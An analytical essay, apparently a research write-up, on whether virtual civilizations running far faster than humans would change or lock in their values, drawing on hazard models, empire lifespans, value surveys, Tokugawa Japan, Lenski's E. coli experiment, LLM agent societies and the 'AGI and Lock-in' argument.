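Emulations have no bodies to age, but Hanson expects their minds to become inflexible after about a subjective century. At a speed-up of 1,000, succession would then happen a thousand times more often in external time. How much that matters is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues report Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but they also cite an analysis by Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

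Population turnover need not depend on thinking speed. Karnofsky expects digital people to fill the available computing capacity quickly, after which a society might change its membership slowly or not at all. If a society replaces a tenth of its population each external year, its turnover per external year is the same at any speed. But if it retires everyone after a subjective century, it replaces its whole population ten times per external year at a speed-up of 1,000.

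New technology has often changed values. Finnveden and colleagues mention farming, which brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. Fast minds could design new technology quickly, but they would have to wait for physical experiments. Sandberg similarly observes that a fast program's internal bugs appear quickly, while bugs that depend on the outside world can stay hidden for a long time because testing for them requires waiting for outside events.

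New inventions stop disrupting a society once it reaches technological maturity, when every major technology exists. A fast society might get there in fewer external years, but it could go through the same inventions and the same total disruption along the way. Disruption might also end before maturity, if one coalition became so dominant that no invention could help its rivals catch up.

Of everything in the table, ideas depend most on subjective time, because arguing requires only minds and time. Finnveden and colleagues think that technological progress alone would rarely change a society's values, but that philosophical reflection might. A society that feared such a change could ban certain lines of inquiry. Karnofsky adds that elected governments seek change because they want to improve people's lives. He expects improvement to slow eventually, as less remains to improve.

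Rebels plan and recruit in subjective time. *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes coups, which soldiers or officials carry out or permit, from uprisings that succeed against loyal forces. Reliable automated guards would prevent coups, and a large enough advantage in power would defeat uprisings. In a virtual society that advantage could be extreme, because whoever controls the server can watch and alter everything on it, and the danger would then come mainly from the controllers.

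Earthquakes and asteroid impacts happen at the same rate in external time however fast a virtual civilization runs. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of destroying humanity or permanently ending its civilization. If a virtual civilization running 1,000 times faster faced the same risk, that risk would be spread over 100,000 subjective years. A civilization running in one building could protect itself from local disasters by storing copies elsewhere.

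Whether more subjective time brings more attacks from outside depends on who the attacker is. Human armies move in external time, while a rival virtual society could plan a war as fast as its victim could prepare for one. Outsiders can also cause change without fighting. Japan had almost given up guns during its isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet visited in 1853. Karnofsky considers competition between societies the cause of change that is hardest to remove with technology. He thinks this competition might still end if one power gained a decisive lead, if the main powers agreed to divide up the available territory, or if defence proved much easier than attack.

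Since some dangers follow one clock and some the other, the hazard has two parts. Let *a* be the risk per subjective year from internal causes, and *b* the risk per external year from outside ones. Then

risk per external year ≈ *s* × *a* + *b*

risk per subjective year ≈ *a* + *b* / *s*

Running faster raises the first and lowers the second. For example, let *a* be 1 in 10,000 and *b* be 1 in 1,000. At human speed, the society can expect about 900 years before its first disaster, and most of the danger comes from external causes. At a speed-up of 1,000, it can expect nearly 10,000 subjective years, or under ten external years, and almost all of the danger comes from internal causes. Its inhabitants would see their society as unusually secure, while the humans who relied on it would see it as fragile.

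Some dangers don't fit either term. Sandberg distinguishes a state risk, which lasts as long as a dangerous situation does, from a transition risk, which a society faces once, when it moves from one situation to another. The possibility of nuclear war is a state risk, and a radical disarmament deal would be a transition risk. Running a society faster shortens its state risks in external time if thinking faster helps it find a way out. It doesn't multiply transition risks, and it gives the society more subjective time to prepare for them.

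### Four models of value change

Change can come as an upheaval or as a gradual shift in values. The four models below make different assumptions about how it happens. In each, *τ* = *s* × *t* is the number of subjective years that pass. In the two models of gradual change, *σ* is the size of a typical random shift in one subjective year, on whatever scale researchers use to measure values. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

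| Model | Formula | Ten external years at human speed | Ten external years at *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 per subjective year | 1 − e^(−*hτ*) | 0.1% risk | 63% risk |
| Random walk | *σ*√*τ* | 3.2*σ* from the start | 100*σ* from the start |
| Walk pulled back by a fraction *k* = 1% per subjective year | *σ*√((1 − e^(−2*kτ*)) / 2*k*) | 3.0*σ* from the centre | 7.1*σ* from the centre |
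| Unknown hazard, in a society already *T* = 100 subjective years old | *τ* / (*T* + *τ*) | 9% risk | 99% risk |

**Constant hazard.** If the chance of a change is the same in every subjective year, a thousandfold speed-up makes a small risk per calendar year almost a thousand times larger. The same formula applies to welcome changes and to changes that prevent further change. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if a society has a fixed chance each year of settling into a permanent state, it will eventually do so.

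Suppose a society has a yearly chance *h* of an upheaval and a yearly chance *l* of settling down for good. The chance that the upheaval comes first is *h* / (*h* + *l*). If both follow subjective time, a faster society reaches one of the two outcomes sooner, but the chance that the upheaval comes first stays the same.

In a **random walk** model, a society's values take a step in a random direction each subjective year. Many steps cancel out, so the typical distance from the starting values grows with the square root of subjective time. Running the society a thousand times faster therefore multiplies its typical drift over the same calendar period by about 32.

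The steps don't cancel out if they tend to go in one direction, as they might if competition keeps rewarding the same traits. Distance then grows in proportion to subjective time. Even a weak tendency eventually outweighs the randomness. If the average yearly push is a hundredth of a typical random step, this takes ten thousand subjective years, or ten external years at a speed-up of 1,000.

**In a random walk pulled back to a centre**, values still move at random, but something draws them back. If the pull is 1% per subjective year, their typical distance from the centre stops growing after a few subjective centuries, though the values keep changing. A thousandfold speed-up over ten external years therefore little more than doubles that distance.

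Human nature might limit how far values drift. In his Econlib review, Caplan rejected Hanson's claim that people's habits and attitudes differ greatly from their ancestors'. He finds the characters of Shakespeare and the Roman historians at least as believable as modern ones. If he is right, unmodified emulations might keep returning to familiar values for thousands of subjective years. This tendency would weaken once they learned to edit their own minds. A constant human nature also wouldn't guarantee peace, since the Romans those historians describe often fought civil wars.

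More subjective time also gives a society more chances to reach rare extremes. In a note about choosing among many tasks, Sandberg gives the expected largest of *N* draws from a bell curve as roughly √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the mean. Going from a thousand draws to a million raises this maximum only from about 3.7 to 5.3 standard deviations. But if a society cannot return after crossing some threshold, such as abolishing elections or deleting the opposition, one extreme excursion is enough to change it permanently. The risk of crossing such a threshold behaves much like a constant hazard.

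**Unknown hazard.** The first model assumes that *h* is known. In practice observers would have to estimate it, and a society that has survived for a long time probably has a low risk. Caplan's 0.5% per generation could mean that every generation runs that risk, or that one society in two hundred has a fatal flaw that destroys it in the first generation while the rest are safe. The first-generation risk is the same in both cases, but after a hundred generations the total is about 40% in the first case and still 0.5% in the second.

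Lindy's law is one way to extrapolate from survival. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) states it as a formula in which expected remaining life is proportional to present age. A related rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott sets the hazard at age *T* to 1/*T*, so anything that has lasted to a given age has an even chance of reaching twice that age. The table uses Gott's rule.

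If a society has always run at the same speed, the speed-up cancels out of Gott's rule. A society that has lasted ten external years has a 50% chance of lasting ten more, whether it experiences ten subjective years in each external year or ten thousand. The result changes if the speed changes. Suppose a virtual society runs at human speed for a century and then accelerates a thousandfold. Applied to external time, Gott's rule gives it about a 1% chance of failing in the next external year. Applied to subjective time, the rule gives a 91% chance for the same period, because the society is about to live through ten times its entire history. Long survival at low speed is therefore weak evidence that a society will survive at high speed.

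*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* warns against using Gott's rule where other information exists. By his own rule, Gott at age 46 had a one in three chance of living past 139, which nobody who knows how long people live would accept. Assuming a constant hazard is the opposite mistake, because it ignores past survival. The paper recommends including known time scales in the estimate, and describes intermediate models in which the hazard falls with age but a known time scale still has an effect. For emulations, one such scale might be the length of a working career.

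None of the four models fits every kind of change, but measured rates of change in real societies and populations can narrow the choice. A thousandfold speed-up produces a thousand times as much change only if the hazard stays constant and small, or if drift has a steady direction.

### The change budget

Sandberg argues that whether a society remains the same society depends on how much it changes, not on how much time passes. He says that people, organizations and software have a "change budget", the amount of modification they can absorb without losing their identity. Learning, forgetting and reorganizing all use up this budget, and faster information processing uses it up sooner.

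Suppose a society's founders would disown it once its values had moved 20*σ* from theirs. In the random-walk model, the society typically reaches that limit after 400 subjective years, which take four centuries at human speed and less than five months at a speed-up of 1,000. In the pulled-back model, its typical distance never exceeds 7.1*σ*, so it would stay within the limit nearly all the time. A fast society that spent a subjective millennium repeating the same routines would move only a small fraction of the way to the limit.

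The budget also depends on who is judging. Sandberg notes that observers can disagree about which features are essential to a thing's identity, and that people may accept a gradual transformation when they would reject the same one done at once. Pace therefore matters to some extent after all. The inhabitants of a fast society might accept a change as gradual, while the humans outside might feel they were suddenly dealing with strangers.

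### Finite memory

A mind that lives forever must either repeat itself or keep changing. In *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the choice as either endless repetition without memory or experiences so different that the future being may no longer count as the same person. A closed system has a limited number of distinguishable states, so it must eventually return to one of them.

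A computer with *N* bits of memory has 2^*N* possible states. If it runs a fixed program without outside input, it must repeat a state within 2^*N* steps, and from then on it loops. In a 2002 mailing-list post, Finney pointed out that minds caught in the loop could not tell. *Re: Life in an Open Universe*, a post on the same archive, calculates that memory needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of steps to avoid looping. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, and therefore the maximum number of steps before a repeat.

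The limit hardly matters in practice. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running for 10⁵⁰ years at the maximum speed quantum mechanics allows, would perform about 10¹⁰⁸ steps, and 360 bits are enough to give each step a different state. A virtual civilization would have far more memory.

Broad features would repeat much earlier. If historians described each subjective year by answering twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether the society had elections or allowed copying, there would be about a million possible combinations of answers. At a million times human speed, some combination would have to recur within about one external year. The same type of society would then have occurred twice, though the people and events might be new.

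Forgetting is a more immediate problem. *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), also by Schwitzgebel, observes that eighty billion neurons can store only a limited amount, so anyone with a human brain who lived long enough would forget. More storage postpones the forgetting. Dyson planned unlimited memory for his immortal civilization because he thought immortality hardly worthwhile if one must "erase all trace of one's origins" to make room for new experience (quoted in Up@dawn 2.0, 2020).

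The energy budget determines how quickly a society fills its archive. At the efficiency of a human brain, a gigawatt supports fifty million mind-years per external year. If each mind-year leaves one gigabyte of records, the society produces 50 petabytes per external year, whatever its speed, and fills a 500-petabyte archive in ten years. The archive would hold ten years of history for fifty million people at human speed, or ten thousand years for fifty thousand people at a speed-up of 1,000. A small, fast society can therefore keep a longer history in the same storage, but it must still eventually delete or compress old records.

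If a society deletes its founders' records, large changes can go unnoticed. In the random-walk model, generations 25 subjective years apart typically differ by 5*σ*, so each may find the previous one only a little old-fashioned. After ten thousand subjective years, the society is typically 100*σ* from its founders, but nobody can see this by comparing one generation with the next.

To detect the change, the society needs a reference copy that later generations do not revise. A written constitution takes little storage, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that people cannot settle from a text what its writers would have thought about problems they never met. A stored emulation of a founder could answer questions about new problems. While paused, it would need storage but almost no computation, and it would have no new experiences to change its mind. It would start learning about the present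 whenever the society woke it, so a careful archivist would question a new copy each time and leave the original paused.

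## What do long-running societies and populations show?

No fast virtual civilization exists, so the nearest evidence comes from human states, opinion surveys, bacteria and small societies of software agents. State lifespans offer the most direct test of the constant-hazard model, in which the yearly risk of collapse never changes. Under that model, lifespans follow an exponential distribution, so short ones are common, long ones are rare, and a state's age does not help predict how much longer it will last.

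### How long states and empires last

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that among 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, an empire was as likely to fall at age 20 as at age 200.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210 and a standard deviation of 310. These figures are close to those of an exponential distribution, which has a standard deviation equal to its mean and a median about 0.69 times its mean, or 207 years here. A statistical test also found no significant departure from the exponential curve, though it was less likely to detect one because Ciliberti set the curve's average from the same data.

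A constant risk fits the oldest empires less well. With an average life of 298 years, about six of the 168 empires should last more than 1,000 years, and at least five did. But two of those, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in south India, lasted around 2,000 years, and even one empire lasting that long would be unlikely if the risk were constant.

Sandberg found something similar for civilizations. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that exponential decay was the best fit he could find for how long they last, so they have a kind of half-life and probably collapse through bad luck rather than accumulated decline. He also warned of selection bias, because people may not count a society as a civilization if it collapsed right away.

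Individual rulers show the same pattern on a shorter scale. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg studied the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. The chance that a reign would end in a given year did not depend on how long the emperor had already ruled, and half of all reigns ended within ten years. The average reign therefore lasted about 14 years, and an empire with Ciliberti's median lifespan would span about fifteen reigns.

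Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. They used a data set of 324 states called MOROS and, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), a second set of 291 from Seshat, a databank of historical societies. This pattern is milder than human ageing, in which the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years without levelling off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

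### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement may come from missing records. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that collapsed within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may also classify such a state as an uprising, as they might England's eleven-year republic. Researchers sampled most of Seshat at hundred-year intervals, so a short-lived state could fall between two samples. If the data omit many states that collapsed early, young states will seem less likely to collapse than they were.

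Wand modelled this by multiplying two curves. The first is the exponential curve for a constant risk, and the second is the chance that a state enters the data, which rises with its lifespan *t*:

recorded states with lifespan *t* ∝ e^(−*λt*) × (1 − e^(−*μt*))

Here *λ* is the yearly risk of ending, and *μ* sets how quickly a state's chance of leaving a record grows as it lasts. If both are 0.5% a year, a state that lasted 20 years has about a 10% chance of leaving a record, and one that lasted 200 years has a 63% chance. The most common recorded lifespan would be about 139 years, even though a state's risk of ending does not rise with age.

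For the MOROS data, Wand's model fits almost as well as the one in which states age, with a difference of only about 1.1 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. For Seshat, the ageing model has a somewhat larger advantage. Wand's result means the data used by Scheffer and colleagues cannot yet separate ageing from poor record-keeping, though he does not claim to have refuted them.

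Ciliberti's list gives Wand's explanation some support. It has better coverage of short-lived empires, including several that lasted only a few years, such as the Third Reich and the First Mexican Empire, and are recent enough that historians could hardly miss them. The list shows no clear early period when empires were less likely to end.

Researchers also disagree about what they are counting. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, writes that a state's "end" can be the collapse of its whole society, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or only a change of ruling elite. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires count as one, but each Chinese dynasty counts separately. Kemp left Elam out of MOROS because either its statehood or its dates were too uncertain.

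Small samples make ageing even harder to detect. If Arbesman's 41 empires faced a constant risk of collapse and lasted 220 years on average, about eight should have fallen within their first fifty years. He could not have reliably distinguished that from a slightly lower risk in the early years, with five or six empires falling in that time.

### What the lifespans imply for a fast society

Both sides of the dispute find that the risk that a state will end is roughly constant after its first two centuries, which take 73 external days at a speed-up of 1,000. Ciliberti's average implies a yearly risk of about 0.34%. If all of this risk followed subjective time, a society running 1,000 times faster than a human one would have a 3.5% chance of surviving its first external year.

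That figure is probably too pessimistic, because some causes of collapse would not speed up. Ciliberti thinks large empires mostly fell to rare outside shocks, such as invasions and climate crises. If only a tenth of the historical risk came from internal causes that speed up with subjective time, the chance of collapse in the first external year would be about 29%.

The data are not enough to determine the true share. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, a co-author of the ageing study, told Washington State University that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. Three of the mechanisms that Scheffer and colleagues suggest could arise in a virtual society: growing inequality, increasing complexity and extractive institutions. Another, environmental degradation, has no obvious counterpart there, except perhaps failing hardware.

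Institutions can also repair themselves. Sandberg describes a study of a century of rules at Stanford University. The rulebook grew until it reached a steady state, with the university compressing old rules as it added new ones. He also observes that surprisingly few cities have died. Jericho, arguably the oldest surviving city, began not long after the Ice Age.

The Pueblo maize farmers of the southwestern United States show the opposite pattern. They went through crises around the years 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and Resilience reports that each recovery was slower than the one before. This suggests that slower recovery could be a warning sign even while a society looks intact, though four crises are too few to establish a law.

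An empire's size may not give the same warning of collapse. Ciliberti measured each empire by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed that size until they collapsed. Longer-lived empires usually shrank over the last fifth of their lives. Ciliberti interprets the sudden endings as a sign of outside shocks, but a coup or a civil war could produce the same territorial record.

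Whether a state survives is also weak evidence of whether its people's values have changed. Subjects can go on farming, worshipping and raising children as before after their dynasty falls, and the citizens of a surviving state can come to reject much of what its founders believed.

### Values over forty years

The best long record of values across many countries is the World Values Survey, which has repeated many of the same questions since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed answers given up to 2022 by about 406,000 people in 76 countries to see whether national values were converging as countries modernized and traded more.

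"Worldwide divergence of values" found that countries' values grew further apart overall between 1981 and 2022. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. But countries in the same region became more alike, and countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period.

Western countries moved in a fairly steady direction on tolerance, and neighbours influenced one another or responded to the same conditions, so neither result looks like a set of independent random walks. If a fast civilization split into separate regions, each region might likewise grow more uniform as it diverged from the others.

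It also matters whether a society's values change because its members change their minds or because new members replace old ones. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined Americans who answered the same questions three times over four years. On most topics, people who changed an answer tended to drift back later. This resembles a random walk that is pulled back towards an outlook the person formed earlier in life.

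If emulated minds behaved in the same way, a society with fixed membership would change slowly, and one that replaced its members every subjective century would change much faster. The human pattern has exceptions, however. Gallup found that support for legal same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s. Generational replacement alone is too slow to explain that rise, which means many people must have changed their minds and not changed back.

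Forty years of surveys would take less than 15 external days at a speed-up of 1,000, but forty years is too short to show whether values drift without limit or stay near a centre. If values move by a typical random step *σ* each year, after forty years an unrestricted random walk is typically 6.3*σ* from its start, while one with a 1% yearly pull towards a centre is about 5.2*σ* away. Sampling error and changes in how people understand the questions could easily hide that difference. It becomes large only over centuries, and no survey has run that long.

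### Tokugawa Japan

Fifteen Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, longer than any survey has run, and their government tried to limit change. In the 1630s it expelled the Portuguese, banned Japanese people from travelling abroad, and confined most foreign trade to a few supervised places. Dutch and Chinese merchants could still trade at Nagasaki, and some regional lords dealt with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu in the north.

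The political order was stable. After the government crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries. The shoguns controlled regional lords by making them spend much of their time in the capital, Edo, and leave their families there when they went home. The law continued to rank samurai above farmers, artisans and merchants.

The economy and society beneath that order changed a great deal. The population probably grew by at least half between 1600 and the 1720s, to around 30 million, though estimates for 1600 vary widely. It then stayed nearly flat for over a century. Edo grew from a small castle town into a city of about a million people. Merchants in Osaka traded claims on undelivered rice, and in 1730 the shogun's government officially recognized their exchange. Many samurai, who received fixed incomes in rice, fell into debt to merchants who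 were supposed to be their inferiors.

Schools spread, and after the government relaxed its ban on foreign books in 1720, scholars studied European medicine and astronomy through Dutch texts. Other scholars studied ancient Japanese writings and placed new emphasis on the emperor, though emperors had held little power for centuries. Peasant protests became more common later in the period, particularly during the famines of the 1780s and 1830s.

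American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within fifteen years, rebels from powerful western domains had overthrown the shogunate in the emperor's name. The warships set off the crisis, but the debts, grievances and ideas behind the rebellion had built up for generations. In terms of the two-part hazard, an external event struck a society whose internal condition had made it vulnerable.

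The Tokugawa period would fit into about 96 external days at a speed-up of 1,000. It shows that a regime can keep its form for more than two centuries while wealth and belief change. A single case is not enough to establish how often this happens, and historians remember this one partly because it lasted so long. An isolated regime that failed after ten years would be less familiar.

### Bacteria in a constant environment

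Unlike history, a laboratory experiment can keep the environment constant and follow several copies of the same population. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical cells. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population into a fresh flask with the same small supply of glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, in about 6.6 generations, and then run out of food until the next transfer.

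Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive. They measure fitness by letting evolved bacteria compete with the ancestor and comparing how fast each grows. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, did this for 50,000 generations. The average fitness closely followed a power law:

fitness relative to the ancestor = (1 + 0.00515 × generations)^0.095

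| Generations | Fitness on this curve | The same number of human generations, at 25 years each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 years |
| 500 | 1.13 | 12,500 years |
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 125,000 years |
| 50,000 | 1.70 | 1.25 million years |

The bacteria's fitness gains slowed greatly but did not stop. A power law fitted the measurements better than a curve that levels off at a maximum. When the researchers fitted the power law to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later measurements well. On this curve, every tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies fitness by about 1.24, with no upper limit. The bacteria must reach some physical limit, but they had not reached it after 50,000 generations in an unchanging environment.

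The genomes changed more steadily than fitness did. For *The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations* (2017), Benjamin Good and colleagues sequenced samples from all twelve populations at regular intervals. New mutations kept spreading long after fitness gains had slowed. In most populations, two lineages coexisted for thousands of generations because the bacteria had changed the conditions in the flask for one another. Half the populations also evolved much higher mutation rates.

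The growth medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one of the twelve flasks evolved the ability to do so. Outside conditions had stayed the same, but the flask became visibly cloudier because it held many more bacteria. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) revived frozen ancestors from that population and let them evolve again. The ability reappeared only rarely, and mainly in ancestors from later generations, so it probably depended on earlier mutations.

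The experiment shows that a constant environment does not end internal change, but it is a weak guide to how values change. Bacteria adapt because some reproduce faster than others, not by arguing about values or deciding to keep a promise. Researchers can track the direction of that adaptation by measuring fitness, but they have no comparable single scale for values. A virtual society might also fix its membership so that faster copying brought no advantage. The comparison is closest for the competition over computing resources that Hutter describes, where traits that help minds spread could keep accumulating long after the founders expected the society to settle.

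### Societies of language-model agents

Populations of software agents are the closest technology to a virtual civilization. The agents in these studies are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) that researchers have given memories and allowed to interact. In an early study, *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed 25 agents in a simulated town for two simulated days and measured how news travelled. At the start, one agent was planning a Valentine's Day party, and by the end thirteen agents knew about it.

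Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) studied how agents form shared rules in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. In each round, two agents from a group of 24 to 200 met and each picked a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. The agents could remember only their own recent meetings, but the whole group still settled on one name. Groups settled on some names more often than expected by chance, even when individual agents showed no preference for them.

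The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched to the new name. The number needed varied widely with the language model and the group's existing convention. A convention could therefore look completely stable until a slightly larger minority overturned it. But the choice of a name has no moral weight, and agents might defend a value more stubbornly.

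Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) put groups of agents, in some runs more than a thousand, into the video game Minecraft. In one test, a small town of agents paid taxes under a written constitution and could vote to amend it. A few influential agents argued for higher or lower taxes, and the town's laws and payments moved in the direction they argued for. The researchers had chosen both the issue and the influencers, so the test shows that agents can change an institution but not how often they would do so unprompted.

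The largest of these societies is more recent. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform with tens of thousands of agents. The agents need food and rest, make goods in several stages, and have to study before they can take better jobs. They trade on an automated market where every purchase moves the price. Each agent also keeps a written profile of itself, including its personality and values, and revises it based on experience.

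The researchers collected about 555,000 market records. Prices occasionally made extreme jumps, and large movements tended to come in clusters, as they do in real markets. More educated agents tended to be richer, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This result was partly built in, because the platform's designers required education for better jobs.

Fan and colleagues also examined about 485,000 recorded changes in the agents' states and report that the agents' profiles developed coherently over time. Human users could give agents long-term goals or short commands, and profiles changed more in the short term when users intervened more often. Because users could intervene throughout, the society's history cannot show how the agents would have developed without human influence.

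None of these experiments measured how a society's values change over a long history. A coherent profile can still change over time, because small revisions can add up. Researchers could test this better by borrowing Lenski's method: seal off a population, save copies of the first agents, let the rest run through many generations of replacement, and then ask the founders and their successors the same moral questions. Even if the values stayed stable, the result might not apply to other minds, because language models start with human values learned from human writing and might keep returning to them.

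### Which model each case favours

| Evidence | Model of change it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespans of states and empires | Constant hazard after the first two centuries; a rising one before that, if Scheffer and colleagues are right | Cannot separate internal causes from external ones |
| Value surveys | Steady drift in one direction for some values; a pull back to a personal baseline for most individuals | Cover only forty years |
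| Tokugawa Japan | A hazard with an internal and an external part | One case, known partly because it lasted |
| *E. coli* | Steady drift in one direction, slowing but with no limit found | Selection for growth, not change of values |
| Language-model agents | A pull towards a shared convention, until a committed group crosses a threshold | Simple conventions and strong human influence |

No case clearly favours a pure random walk. The lifespans also give little support to the unknown-hazard model. If some empires had been much sturdier than others, the fragile ones would have died out early, and the spread of lifetimes would have been far larger than their average. Ciliberti's figures show hardly any such excess, apart from the two empires that lasted around 2,000 years.

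The state data suggest that the institutions of a society running 1,000 times faster than a human one would face a real danger of collapse within one external year. The individual survey data suggest that its members' values might change much less, if the same members stayed.

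## Can a civilization keep its values fixed however much subjective time passes?

A society running at a million times human speed must keep its values for a million subjective years, about two hundred times the length of recorded history, to keep them for one external year. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the fullest argument that a digital society could do this. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim only that AGI would make extreme stability feasible. They say little about whether anyone would want it, and they think that locking in bad values could be a catastrophe. Riedel's earlier *Value lock-in notes* (2021) reviews the arguments for and against the idea that a stable, goal-directed AGI could fix its own goals permanently.

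### Preserve, execute, protect

The society must first preserve a full specification of its values. Stored minds do this better than texts because they can answer new questions. If brain emulation never works, the founders could train an AI system to hold their values, discuss many difficult cases with it, and store it with a lot of data about themselves. Finnveden and colleagues think this could preserve very different goals, from keeping decisions democratic to honouring a particular religion.

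Someone must then act on those values faithfully. Human institutions depend on staff who also want status, sex and survival. A digital institution could fill every essential post with minds designed for loyalty and tested in simulated crises. That would require solving the alignment problem of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Nobody has solved it, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an easier version would be enough. The systems would need only human-level ability. They could be slow and expensive to build, because an institution that already dominated the world could ban faster rivals. Their values could differ slightly from the founders', as long as they never had to hand power to a successor.

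Finally, the institution must prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, so loyal minds can do all the essential work and watch everyone else. In 2022, renting hardware that probably matched the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and they expect the price to fall. They think the institution would mainly need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping to unclaimed parts of space. They are least sure about cybersecurity, since one hack might cause worldwide damage in a highly centralized society.

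Watchers would also use some of a virtual civilization's energy. If every resident had a full-time watcher running at the resident's speed, the same power supply would support only half as many residents.

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about preservation and protection solid. They are somewhat less certain about faithful execution, because they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so while stagnating completely. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel, and the civilization might encounter aliens or unpredictable physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and they say its feasibility deserves a probability of at least 20%.

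These periods are in external years. At a speed-up of 1,000, a million external years contain a billion subjective ones, so officials would have a thousand times as long to think and change their minds. Speeding up therefore creates the most difficulty for faithful execution, the step Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about.

### How copies outvote errors

Suppose the maintenance layer keeps several copies of a founder's mind. At regular intervals it compares them and overwrites any copy that disagrees with the majority. Each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between repairs, and the copies fail independently. The society loses the original only if more than half the copies fail in the same interval. For *n* copies, each with a failure chance of *p*,

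chance of loss per interval = sum over all *k* > *n*/2 of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *n*.

| Copies | Chance of loss in one interval | Average wait for a loss, with one repair per subjective day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 days |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 9 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 280 years |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 4.5 billion years |
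| 25 | 1 in 22 quintillion | 59 quadrillion years |

Going from five copies to fifteen cuts the risk by a factor of about 16 million. A society that ran a million times faster and still repaired its archive every subjective day would make a million times as many repairs in the same external time, but the ten extra copies would more than offset the added risk. This calculation overstates that added risk, because many hardware faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays, depend on external time, and each copy would have only a millionth as long to fail between repairs.

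The society needs this much protection only for crucial files. If a founder's mind took up one petabyte, fifteen copies would fill 3% of a 500-petabyte archive.

Computation needs protection too, because an error in one step can spoil all the later ones. The simplest method is to perform each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the hardware needed to keep the error rate constant grows with the logarithm of the number of operations *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w*. If a computation grew from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ operations, each operation would take only a fifth more work. A civilization with a fixed power supply would avoid even this increase when it sped up, because its population would shrink in proportion and it would perform about as many operations per external year as before.

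Formation Research accepts this part of the argument and says that nobody has worked explicitly on it since. It contrasts digital rulers with those of North Korea, where the regime has tried to stay the same but has changed somewhat with each new leader.

The calculation fails if one event damages all the copies. Storing them far apart gives little protection against a faulty software update, which could corrupt every copy before the next repair.

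Error correction would also remove one source of evolution. Lenski's bacteria kept adapting because copying errors produced new variants. A digital society could make such errors extremely rare, so new copies of a mind would start out identical, though they would still diverge as they had different experiences.

### When nothing has gone wrong with the hardware

Suppose a loyal official reads an argument against one of the founders' principles and finds it convincing. Her opinion has changed even though the computer stored and processed every bit correctly, so error correction will preserve the new opinion just as it preserved the old one.

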